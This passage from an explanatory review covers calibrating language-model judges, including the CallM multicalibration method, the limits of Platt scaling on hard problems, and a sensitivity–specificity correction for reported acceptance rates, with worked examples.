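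*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies this to judges that choose between two answers. The judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, states its confidence that the first answer is better. A correction program takes this confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. It learns from human preferences which groups of comparisons the judge is over- or underconfident about, even if nobody has defined those groups in advance.

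The method, CallM, improved both accuracy and calibration on five collections of human-labeled pairs. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, fell by about 24%. On the largest collection, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On the smallest, with 709 comparisons, CallM only matched the best competing method, at 81%. Adding labels for known biases, such as which answer came first or was longer, generally reduced the calibration error further.

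Accuracy can improve because the correction moves some scores across the 0.5 cutoff. The paper proves that

gain in accuracy ≥ E[|2f*(X) − 1| × 1{verdict changed}] − remaining calibration error,

where f* is the corrected score. Suppose the correction changes 10% of verdicts, and the new scores give each new verdict a 70% chance of being right. If the scores are perfectly multicalibrated, 7 in every 100 verdicts become right and 3 become wrong, for a gain of 4 points. The formula gives the same result, 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04.

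The paper leaves the scoring of single items to future work, so it is not yet known whether the gain would carry over to steps. A test would need step labels instead of preferences. For a judge that predicts whether a partial chain will succeed, the labels would be success probabilities as Park and colleagues define them, measured with the model that will finish the chains. The correction would have only the partial chain to work from, and useful groups might include early steps, redundant steps and steps by a particular model. All steps from one problem would have to be kept together, in either the fitting set or the test set, or the test would overstate the gain.

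The labeled steps should also come from the search itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows the problem with using other data. Its judge used Platt scaling, a correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted on answers of mixed difficulty. On hard problems, its scores were too high on average (0.28, when only 17% of the answers were right), yet a cutoff of 0.5 still rejected 35% of the right answers. Lowering all the scores to fix the average would have made these false rejections worse. The judge still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

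### Correcting only the reported average

A developer who only wants to know what share of the steps is correct can use a correction from medical testing, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct items it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong items it rejects), both estimated from a sample that people have labeled.

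Let θ be the true share of correct items. The judge accepts some correct items and some wrong ones, so

observed acceptance = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with θ gives

observed acceptance = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed acceptance + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed acceptance rate of 0.50, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected share of correct steps is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. If 200 of 300 steps are correct, the judge accepts 140 of them and 10 of the 100 wrong steps, for a total of 150, which matches the observed rate of 0.50.

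This judge is too strict, but its acceptance rate can still be higher than the share of steps that are correct. If 10% of steps were correct, it would rightly accept 7% of all steps and wrongly accept 9%, for a total of 16%. With these error rates, the acceptance rate is too high whenever fewer than 25% of steps are correct.

The estimate can be quite uncertain. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labeled items, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.77, even if the judge scores unlimited steps. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and found that using the human labels directly would have given a steadier estimate than correcting any of the judges' scores. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, correction was the better use of the labels when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

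The correction works even if the share of correct items differs between the labeled sample and the new data, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both. This is doubtful for step judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted correct steps more often in its own *Hard2Verify* solutions than in GPT-5's.

Even with the right error rates, the formula can't restore a pruned chain. In the example with 300 steps, the judge rejects 150, of which 60 are correct. The formula recovers that count but doesn't identify the 60 steps or change any step's score. A developer could respond by lowering the cutoff in the next search. Chains from the current search can be recovered only if the program saved them, and finding the good ones would require a second judge or more continuations.
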